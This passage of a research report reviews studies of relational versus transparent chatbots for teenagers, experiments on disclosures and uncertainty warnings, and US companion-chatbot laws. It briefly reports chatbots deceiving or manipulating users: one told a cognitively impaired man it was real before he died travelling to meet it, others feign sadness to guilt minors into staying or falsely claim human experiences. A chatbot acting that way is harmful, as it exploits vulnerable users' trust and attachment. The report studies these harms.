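| Measure | Who answered | Children who preferred the relational chatbot |
|---|---|---|
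| Family relationships | Parent | 5.3 points worse than those who chose the transparent one, 4.1 worse than those who chose both |
| Peer relationships | Parent | 4.1 points worse than those who chose both |
| Stress | Child | 4.2 points higher than those who chose the transparent one |
| Anxiety | Child | 6.4 points higher than those who chose the transparent one |
| Social isolation | Child | No clear difference from either group |
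| Depressive symptoms | Parent | No clear difference from either group |

According to the abstract, children who preferred the relational style did worse on family relationships, peer relationships, stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style "or both chatbots". Only the result for family relationships fits that description. Peer relationships did not clearly differ between the relational and transparent groups, and neither stress nor anxiety clearly differed between the relational group and the children who liked both.

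The results for family relationships and anxiety are the most reliable. Both would pass a significance threshold six times as strict, to correct for testing six measures. The peer relationships result would narrowly miss that threshold, and the stress result weakened in most of the extra models. But the comparisons with the transparent group depend on at most 35 children, so the true gap in anxiety could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 10 points.

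The paper's title says that relational AI appeals "especially" to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. But the children who chose the relational chatbot had an average anxiety score of 51.3, close to the national average of 50. The children who chose the transparent chatbot were the more unusual group, with an average of 44.9, which is calmer than most children. The title could equally well have said that the transparent chatbot appeals especially to calm children from close families.

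Most calm children still chose the relational chatbot. We can make a rough estimate from the published figures if we assume that anxiety scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Among children who picked one of the two chatbots, about three quarters of those with a low anxiety score of 40 would have chosen the relational one, compared with about nine in ten of those with a high score of 60. A company that worried only about anxious children would therefore overlook most of those who like this style.

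Kim and colleagues suggest that depressive symptoms made no clear difference because parents reported them, and parents may not notice a child's low mood. That could be right, but parents also reported on family relationships, which produced the strongest result. Parents may find it easier to judge how the family gets on than how a child feels. The transparent group also had so few children that the study could have missed a modest link with depression.

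The researchers interpret the whole pattern as social compensation, and connect it with Epley and colleagues' idea that people who need company are quicker to see a machine as human. The results for stress fit social compensation better than Epley's idea, because children under more stress rated the relational chatbot as slightly closer to them emotionally (a correlation of 0.13, reported in the supplement) but no more human-like (−0.01) or trustworthy (0.05). They seem to have liked the offer of closeness without being more inclined to think of the chatbot as a person. Boys also rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five scales, although girls reported more stress, anxiety and isolation, so distress can't be the only thing that makes it appealing.

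### Preferring a chatbot and relying on it

The children read about somebody else's problem and said which chatbot they would pick, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. They didn't chat with either chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure reliance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that relational language "may heighten the risk" of reliance. A child who enjoyed reading the warm replies might find them tiresome after a week, and a child who chose the transparent chatbot in the survey might still use the relational one late at night.

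Finding a chatbot appealing doesn't necessarily mean using it heavily. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Participants who were lonelier, or more worried that others didn't love them, were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people (correlations of 0.11 and 0.15). But they did not use chatbots more often or find them more comforting. None of the participants were under 18, and frequency of use is a crude measure of reliance.

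*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a source of design advice to which Kim contributed, already cites the experiment as evidence that relational AI attracts teenagers, particularly vulnerable ones. It also warns that companies that judge their products by how much people use them will have a reason to make chatbots warmer and more agreeable. The first claim fairly summarizes what the children preferred, apart from the doubts about the word "vulnerable". The warning assumes that warmth makes teenagers use a chatbot more, which is plausible, but a choice between two transcripts can't show it. Companies that have released warmer and cooler versions of the same chatbot may already have records that could show whether it does.

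## Telling people what a chatbot is: experiments with adults and younger children

The children who compared a relational and a transparent chatbot only read transcripts, so the study couldn't test whether a chatbot's description of itself changed how much they relied on it. Experiments with adults have come closer to testing this by telling people what a chatbot is, or changing what it conveys about itself, and then counting how often people accepted its answers.

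### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults in November 2024, all with little knowledge of AI and no background in computing. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos were each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and much the same introduction, and differed mainly in one section and the closing description.

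| Video | Its own section | Closing description of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | How a model predicts the next word | "computer programs" |
| Tool | What a model is useful for and how to word a request | "tools" |
| Companion | How a model can keep people company, like "a close friend who truly cares about you" | "social and intelligent beings" |

Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 to what extent they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings tended to correlate.

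| Capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, which here includes intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them. Most viewers still rated emotional capacities low.

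The machine video did not clearly lower any of these beliefs compared with no video. Most adults already thought that language models feel very little, so there was almost nothing for the video to correct. But it made people feel more positive about language models and more confident about using them.

Trust in what language models produce was lowest after the companion video (4.31 out of 7) and highest after the tool video (4.77), so seeing more of a mind in the chatbot didn't come with more trust. A video that presents a chatbot as a friend may give people less reason to think it gets facts right.

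### Beliefs changed, but overall reliance did not

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there.

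The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed to language models. But it made no clear difference to how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

A short message changed what people believed about a chatbot's mind but did not measurably change how much they relied on it overall. This is direct evidence that correcting such a belief does not necessarily change behaviour.

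Beliefs about a language model's capacities may still have some effect. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement, while attributing emotional capacities to them did not clearly predict agreement. If the belief in cognitive capacities caused the extra agreement, a video that raised this belief by half a point would raise agreement from about 75% to just under 77%. The companion group's agreement rate was close to that, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a gap of one or two percentage points from chance. A much larger change in belief might have had a visible effect.

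The link may not be causal either. About half of the participants rated the mental capacities after working with Theta, so some may have rated them highly because its answers had seemed convincing. Working with Theta could also lower the ratings. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't, so a few minutes with a faulty chatbot apparently undid much of the video's effect.

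The machine video's one effect on reliance was that its viewers accepted fewer of the self-contradictory answers than the other groups did (57% compared with roughly 64%) and slightly more of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a chatbot as a machine may help people stay vigilant. But half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them wouldn't by itself improve anyone's score. The main analysis didn't test whether any video helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer.

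Two features of the task may also have masked effects of the videos. First, all of Theta's answers came with explanations, which may have affected reliance more than the videos did. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), from whom Chen and colleagues took the task, cite earlier evidence that explanations can increase reliance whether or not that reliance is warranted. Second, the companion video was about friendship, while the task was trivia. Someone who comes to believe that a chatbot cares about them has little reason to change their mind about how quickly food travels, but might tell the chatbot more about personal matters such as a divorce.

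### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied that more personal kind of reliance in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and sometimes claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

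The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones, in points out of 100.

| Measure | Difference with a warmer chatbot |
|---|---|
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
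| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, could be chance |

The study measured reliance by asking people about acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. As in the video experiments, beliefs changed more than reliance did, though this time reliance rose a little. To test behaviour as well, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. Overall, 44% did, with no clear difference between the warmer and colder versions. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got more than expected.

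The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. Some of that gap comes from the measure, since few people can act on a chatbot's advice about national policy. Still, it suggests that if a company made its chatbot colder, people with personal problems might rely on it nearly as much.

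In the first session, people found the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4. Over the same weeks, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with a warm chatbot. Much of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People can therefore tire of a chatbot's warmth without becoming less attached to it. The warmer versions had no noticeable effect on people's emotional health or social life after a month.

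Beliefs about consciousness also seemed to depend on repeated conversations. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, a warmer chatbot made no clear difference a month later to whether they believed AI is conscious. Chen and colleagues asked about people's beliefs straight after the video, so the change they found may also have faded within weeks.

Kirk and colleagues compared the warmer chatbots with ones they had deliberately made colder than normal, so removing the warmth from an ordinary product would probably have a smaller effect. The warmer versions also differed in humour, emotion and self-disclosure all at once, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a chatbot stayed warm but regularly mentioned that it has no feelings.

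### Telling young children that a robot has no feelings

Research with robots comes closer to testing that statement alone. Caroline van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2020) had 144 children aged 8 and 9 meet Nao, a small humanoid robot. Some also learned that it lacked human psychological capacities such as emotions and self-awareness. These children saw the robot as less alive, less humanlike and less similar to themselves, and they trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it as the others did.

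In a later experiment by the same group, children aged 7 to 10 learned that a person was controlling the robot. This too made the robot seem less humanlike, but it did not change how much they trusted it or how close they felt to it. Being open with children about a robot may therefore lower their trust only when they learn certain things about it.

The older children in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment did feel less close to the transparent chatbot, but its whole tone was also cooler, whereas van Straten and colleagues mainly varied what children heard about the robot's lack of feelings. The transparent chatbot may have seemed distant mostly because it was less warm, rather than because it admitted having no feelings. This is only a guess, because the children with the robot were younger and had it in front of them.

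The children with the robot also didn't have to decide whether to follow its advice, so we can't tell whether those who trusted it less would have been better at rejecting bad advice or just more likely to reject any advice, good or bad.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also tell people when it is unsure of an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 American adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in 2023. One group had no AI, while three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one of these three groups, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the phrases were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The third saw answers without any such phrases.

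People who saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure" got 72.8% of the questions right, while those who saw none got 63.9% right. The impersonal phrases had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The first-person phrases made people less keen to use the system but did not make it seem more humanlike. The AI was wrong half the time, so it is not surprising that people without it did best, at 74.2%.

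The researchers placed the phrases at random, so a phrase contained no information about whether the answer was wrong and could only help by making people more careful. People reported searching the internet more often when an answer began with "I'm not sure" (34% of the time, compared with 23%), and that may be how they found some of the errors.

The effect of such a phrase can be far larger when people can easily look something up instead. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's", but only 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People who react this strongly to tone would often misjudge which answers to trust if the chatbot's tone had little to do with its accuracy.

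Researchers have since tried other kinds of warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested about 400 American adults on logic questions and on guessing how many beans were in a jar. Some saw the same reminder under every answer to verify it, while others saw the words the model was least certain of in red. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 American adults medical questions and showed the model's uncertainty word by word, for each step of the reasoning, or as one score for the whole answer. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without each warning.

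| Warning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| "It's not clear, but" (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
| Fixed reminder, logic (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Fixed reminder, beans (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% |
| Uncertain words in red, logic (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% |
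| Uncertain words in red, medicine (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| One uncertainty score, medicine (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |

In the bean study, "right" means that the chatbot's number was better than the person's own, and "accepted" means that the person moved more than halfway towards it. The figures for that study also leave out cases where the person already agreed with the chatbot. Several of the changes could be due to chance, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single row.

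In four of the seven rows, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Only the fixed reminder on logic questions improved both figures. The red words had opposite effects in the two studies. In the medical one, they made people more likely to agree with the chatbot overall, perhaps because the unmarked words seemed safe. None of the three displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested made people more accurate. The display for each step of reasoning made people less likely to check links or search the web, possibly because they felt the checking had already been done.

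### Why a general warning lowers trust in good answers too

A general warning makes a person doubt every answer equally, because it doesn't identify the wrong ones. The earlier homework sheet had 20 answers, 4 of them wrong. If a student has time to check only five and picks them at random, they will find one wrong answer on average.

| What the student knows | Which five she checks | Errors she can expect to find |
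|---|---|---|
| "It can make mistakes" | Any five | 1 of 4 |
| "It often gets the dates of minor events wrong", and 3 of the 4 errors are in the five such dates | The five dates | 3 of 4 |
| The same warning, but all the errors are elsewhere | The five dates | 0 of 4 |

She is equally suspicious each time, but she finds three times as many errors with the accurate specific warning as with the general one. The false warning is worse than no warning, because it leads her to check answers that don't need checking and may make her more confident about the rest. That could explain the poor results of the medical study, where the uncertainty came from a model that, like most, was often confident when wrong.

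If a student can't check the answers she doubts and simply rejects them, a general warning can lower her score. On yes-or-no questions, the phrase "It's not clear, but" cut acceptance of right answers by about 12 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 15. Half of the answers were wrong, so this was a small gain. On the homework sheet, the same changes would make a student reject about 1.9 more right answers and only 0.6 more wrong ones, and the loss would grow as chatbots become more accurate.

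A general warning can still help by making people think, but only if thinking or checking can reveal the error. This may be why the fixed reminder improved people's choices on logic questions, where a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument, but not on questions about the number of beans in a jar, where nobody can count the ones hidden in the middle.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether they took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general, but false information from it influenced them just as much. Warnings that described where a system tends to fail worked better, helping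 people spot errors in three kinds of task. The reviewers add that the evidence for these specific warnings is still limited, and they found no experiment that directly compared riskier and safer topics.

People don't necessarily learn where a chatbot fails just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI model. They took the model's track record into account only when the researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

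### What each kind of statement changed

| What people learned | Beliefs about its mind | Trust or attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its nature: it is a machine (adults) | No clear change | No clear change in trust | Same overall, but fewer self-contradictory answers accepted |
| Its feelings: it is like a caring friend (adults) | More thought and feeling | Less trust in its output than after the tool video | Same overall |
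| Its feelings: warm manner for a month (adults) | More like a friend, more conscious | More attachment | Slightly higher, by self-report |
| Its feelings: it has none (ages 8 and 9) | Less humanlike | Less trust, same closeness | Not measured |
| Its accuracy: "I'm not sure, but" (adults) | No clear change | Less willing to use it | Fewer wrong answers accepted |

Only statements about accuracy clearly changed whether people accepted wrong answers. That makes sense, because accuracy is what matters when deciding whether to believe a medical answer. Statements about feelings mainly changed how people saw the relationship. They might matter more when someone decides whether to confide in a chatbot, but nobody in these experiments had to choose between confiding in a chatbot and in a friend.

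Telling adults that a chatbot is a machine had the least effect, probably because they already knew it. This weakens the case for the reminders that some laws now require, though people may need reminding of things they know.

### Whether teenagers would react the same way

There is too little research on teenagers to settle this. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how a system's design affects trust, and 28 reported participants aged 18 or over. In 24, researchers measured trust only by asking people about it, so most of these studies couldn't show how participants behaved.

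The results on accuracy are the most likely to apply to teenagers. The Estonian students in Puppart and Aru's experiment accepted wrong answers about as often as the American adults who saw no uncertainty display in the medical study, although the tasks were different. A short lesson about ChatGPT also made the students reject more right answers, as general warnings often do with adults.

Teenagers may even have an advantage when they use a chatbot for schoolwork, because teachers mark it. A student who gets her homework back with corrections learns which of the chatbot's answers were wrong, which is the kind of feedback adults needed before they adjusted. But she has to remember which answers came from the chatbot, and the marks may arrive a week later. She also wouldn't get this feedback on the chatbot's advice about a friend, because nobody marks it.

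The results on the chatbot's nature are less certain to apply to teenagers. The adults in Chen and colleagues' experiments began with little belief that a chatbot has an emotional life, but nearly half of the American daily users in Bickham and colleagues' survey said they thought of theirs as a real person. If they meant it, there would be more for a video about next-word prediction to correct. But Chen and colleagues' second experiment excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, and a five-minute video may not change the mind of a teenager who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year.

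Warnings that worked in a single session could also become less effective as people get used to them. The researchers who tested the fixed reminder expect people to stop noticing it if they see it under every answer. One of the girls who tried ChatGPT at a science museum was tired of its disclaimers after one visit.

The month-long experiment probably understates how attached some teenagers could become. Kirk and colleagues studied adults who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes on weekdays because researchers had arranged it. A lonely 15-year-old can start whenever they want and talk for hours, often at night, when there is nobody else to talk to.

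## Required reminders that the chatbot is not human

Several American states require companies to tell users that a chatbot is a machine, in some cases every few hours, although telling adults this changed little in experiments. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors.

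### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company sells it, so the law probably covers some general chatbots too. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and most stand-alone voice assistants.

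The law requires four notices.

| Who must get it | What it must convey | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | It is artificially generated and not human | No time set |
| Users the company knows are minors | They are interacting with AI | No time set |
| Users the company knows are minors | They should take a break, and the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | At least every three hours of continuing conversation |
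| All users | Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | No time set |

A company that clearly labels its chatbot as AI may not have to give adults the first notice, because no reasonable person would be misled. It must still tell users it knows are minors that the chatbot is AI. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to notify every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

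The law doesn't define "knows" or "continuing". A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 may never get the reminder, and it is unclear whether a ten-minute pause restarts the three hours. The company must provide the reminder "by default", which suggests that someone could turn it off, but the law doesn't specify who.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports won't cover the reminders, so they can't show whether the reminders reduce reliance.

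### New York, and the rules that start in 2027

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), companies must tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

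New York's law protects more users than California's but probably covers fewer chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. ChatGPT, the chatbot teenagers use most, might therefore count in California but not in New York. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 23% used Gemini, the next most popular.

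California replaced its rules for minors in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. From July 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must tell them in suitable language that it is AI, and repeat this periodically in long conversations, though the law sets no interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

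The table shows what a 15-year-old would get under each law, assuming the company knows their age, the law covers the chatbot, and the company does only what the law requires. California's current law also requires the company to disclose at some point that the chatbot is AI.

| Pattern of use | California until the end of 2026 | New York's reminder law | California from July 2027, default settings |
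|---|---|---|---|
| One four-hour conversation | One reminder, after three hours | A notice at the start and another after three hours | The session ends after an hour |
| Four separate one-hour conversations in a day | No reminder | One notice, at the start of the first | Access ends after the second |

California's reminder appears after three hours, so a teenager who confides in a chatbot for 40 minutes every night would never see it. The new default settings, if they work, will prevent anyone under 18 from talking to a companion chatbot for three hours without a parent's permission. Their time limit is therefore likely to interrupt more long conversations than the old reminder did.

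Adam's Law also changes whom companies must treat as children by requiring them to either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the protections. Eichen and Leong report that if an app can't get a user's age from the phone's operating system, California's proposed rules would not let the company simply take the user's word for it.

California may require no periodic reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, because the old rules for minors seem to end on 1 January, six months before the new ones start. It will still require the notice for people who might be misled.

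Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September 2026 (*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, but the laws differ on when. Washington's will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Congress had done little by late October 2026, the Associated Press reported (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026).

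### Not knowing, losing sight of it, or not minding

A reminder could help a user who believes the chatbot is a person. The consumer group Public Citizen had such users in mind when it wrote in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) that people naturally infer that something that talks must be human. California's notice for users who might be misled is meant to address this problem.

The three-hour reminder for minors needs a different rationale, since the company must already have told them that the chatbot is AI. The reminder could bring this fact back to mind for teenagers who accept it but lose sight of it. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that a chatbot's language and personal replies can make such knowledge "recede during use".

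Some teenagers on the Character.AI forum stayed attached to characters they knew were software, so neither idea applies to them. Whether a reminder helps or harms them depends on how it makes them feel.

### The case for reminders

A reminder costs a company almost nothing to add, and some of the teenagers who told Bickham and colleagues that they thought of their chatbot as a real person may have meant it. Such confusion can be dangerous. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) cites a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. A trusting 12-year-old might believe the same claim.

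It is less clear that a notice would have stopped him, because it would have contradicted what the chatbot was telling him, and he might have believed the chatbot. A rule requiring companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human addresses the danger more directly. Washington's law will include such a rule for users of all ages, according to Tobey and colleagues.

Repeating the reminder also serves a purpose, because a teenager who reads a disclosure when she opens an account may not think of it months later during an argument with her parents. *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* (2025), an article on the blog Naked Capitalism, argues that chatbots should frequently remind users during emotionally sensitive conversations that they are talking to an AI and that it has limits. The reminder about limits may be more useful to someone in distress, because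 she might know she is talking to a program and still expect it to get help for her.

Reminders are also easy to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a notice appeared after three hours much more easily than whether a chatbot encouraged dependence. California's reminder includes advice to take a break, which might help a teenager more late at night than being told that the chatbot isn't human.

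### Whether a reminder can do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued against relying on reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. But they think some reminders could be useful if carefully worded and timed.

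One argument against these reminders is that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Another is that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder might therefore encourage a teenager to share more and become more attached.

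These two arguments are in some tension. If a user already knows that the chatbot isn't human, the notice could encourage him to confide in the chatbot only by bringing that fact to mind. But if the notice can do that, it might also make him more cautious about the chatbot's advice, as lawmakers hope.

Their argument about distress is more persuasive, because a reminder can hurt even someone who already knows the chatbot isn't human. Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". One of the teenagers on Reddit described feeling this way. The researchers expect the risk to depend on the conversation. A reminder during a chat about football is unlikely to upset anyone, but the same reminder might hurt a boy who has just written that he has no friends.

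They also raise a much more serious possibility, that a reminder could strengthen a suicidal user's wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in their final message. This is a good reason to be careful with people in crisis, but it isn't evidence that a reminder contributed to that death.

Some of the criticism concerns a harsher notice than the one New York adopted. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says that New York requires companies to tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required that sentence in capital letters, but the law as passed requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. A lonely user might find the adopted notice easier to read.

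California's current rule and New York's both require a reminder "at least" every three hours, so a company can send one early, before a conversation turns to something painful. But neither lets a company delay a reminder that is due, even if the user is in distress. Laestadius wants research on when companies should pause reminders, though such a pause could break the law.

Teenagers may also stop noticing frequent reminders. An hourly notice in Washington could become as easy to ignore as a cookie banner, although it won't harm teenagers who ignore it. Even a notice that people read may not be enough. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, better-designed warnings probably wouldn't overcome people's deep tendency to see chatbots as human.

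Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Her concerns that reminders may do harm rest on research into attachment and confiding, not on a trial of the required notices. Companies could test whether reminders help or harm by randomly giving users different versions that all meet the legal requirements. They could compare a plain notice with one that suggests contacting a friend, and an early reminder with one that arrives after three hours. They would need to measure how people felt the next day and whom else they talked to, as well as how long they stayed online.

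In California, a study of these reminders would also have to separate the effects of the notice's two parts, the suggestion to take a break and the statement that the chatbot isn't human. If teenagers stop chatting after reading the notice, it could be entirely because of the suggestion to take a break. A company could test this by giving everyone the full notice every three hours and giving some users an extra notice in between that only suggests a break.

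### Rules about what the chatbot itself may say

A one-line notice every three hours saying that the chatbot is artificially generated may not have much effect on a girl if the chatbot has been telling her all evening that it missed her. New York and California have therefore also passed rules about what the chatbot itself says.

New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the reminder law in place. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, using attachment and guilt to keep them chatting. That harm is different from the one the reminders are meant to prevent, because a child can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot while knowing that it is one.

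Experts had been trying to agree on similar limits. Neugnot-Cerioli's March 2026 synthesis drew on consultations with companies and researchers, a two-day workshop, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum that included OpenAI and Google. Product teams from AI companies kept asking the same practical questions, including how human a chatbot should seem and how often it should remind users that it isn't a person.

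In one exercise, workshop participants wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. Both gave nearly the same advice: talk when calm, explain how the jealousy feels and set a boundary if it continues. But the warmer reply also claimed "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and asked the teenager to report back so they could plan the next message together. Participants considered the warmer style riskier even though the advice was sound.

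The table compares what they agreed on for under-18s with the two new laws. The example sentences are illustrations, and some entries for the laws depend on how courts interpret them.

| What the chatbot might say | Workshop participants | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm conscious, just like you" | Never | Companies must try to prevent it | Banned |
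| "I'm in love with you" | Never | Companies must try to prevent it | Banned |
| "Only I really understand you" | Never | Companies must try to prevent it | Banned |
| "You're the smartest person I've ever met" | Not as a habit | Companies must try to prevent it if the praise is excessive | Banned |
| "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" | No agreement | Unclear | Unclear |
| "I want to help you" | No agreement | Unclear | Unclear |

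The first four rows would rule out much of what made the relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment appealing. For example, New York's law forbids implying a personal relationship, as the chatbot did when it promised "I've got your back no matter what happens." The last two rows are harder to judge, because the same sympathetic phrase may both help a frightened teenager accept advice to talk to an adult and make her want to stay with the chatbot.

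The participants' agreement is not evidence about what happens to teenagers. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the workshop didn't establish effects on young people over time, and that young people still had too little involvement in the method and the decisions. Participants also wrote the replies themselves, so the replies may differ from those real products generate.

New York's wording could hinder harmless uses. It bans output suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, even a fictional one, which could stop a 15-year-old from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot as Juliet. It also bans output implying a professional relationship, so a chatbot that says "as your maths tutor" might break the law. Gluck told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation,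 so cautious companies may make their chatbots colder than lawmakers intended, or exclude teenagers altogether.

### Saying only what is true

A chatbot can truthfully say "I'm an AI, not a person", but "I went through jealousy at your age" is clearly false because it was never a teenager. Its statements about feelings are harder to judge.

A chatbot's claim "I care about you" is doubtful. A company can train a model to write or avoid that sentence, so it is poor evidence that the model cares about anyone. But training shapes the claim "I have no feelings" in the same way, and some researchers think that nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to rule out feelings in an AI system. The sentence that New York dropped, about being unable to feel "human emotion", is easier to defend because it doesn't rule out every kind of feeling.

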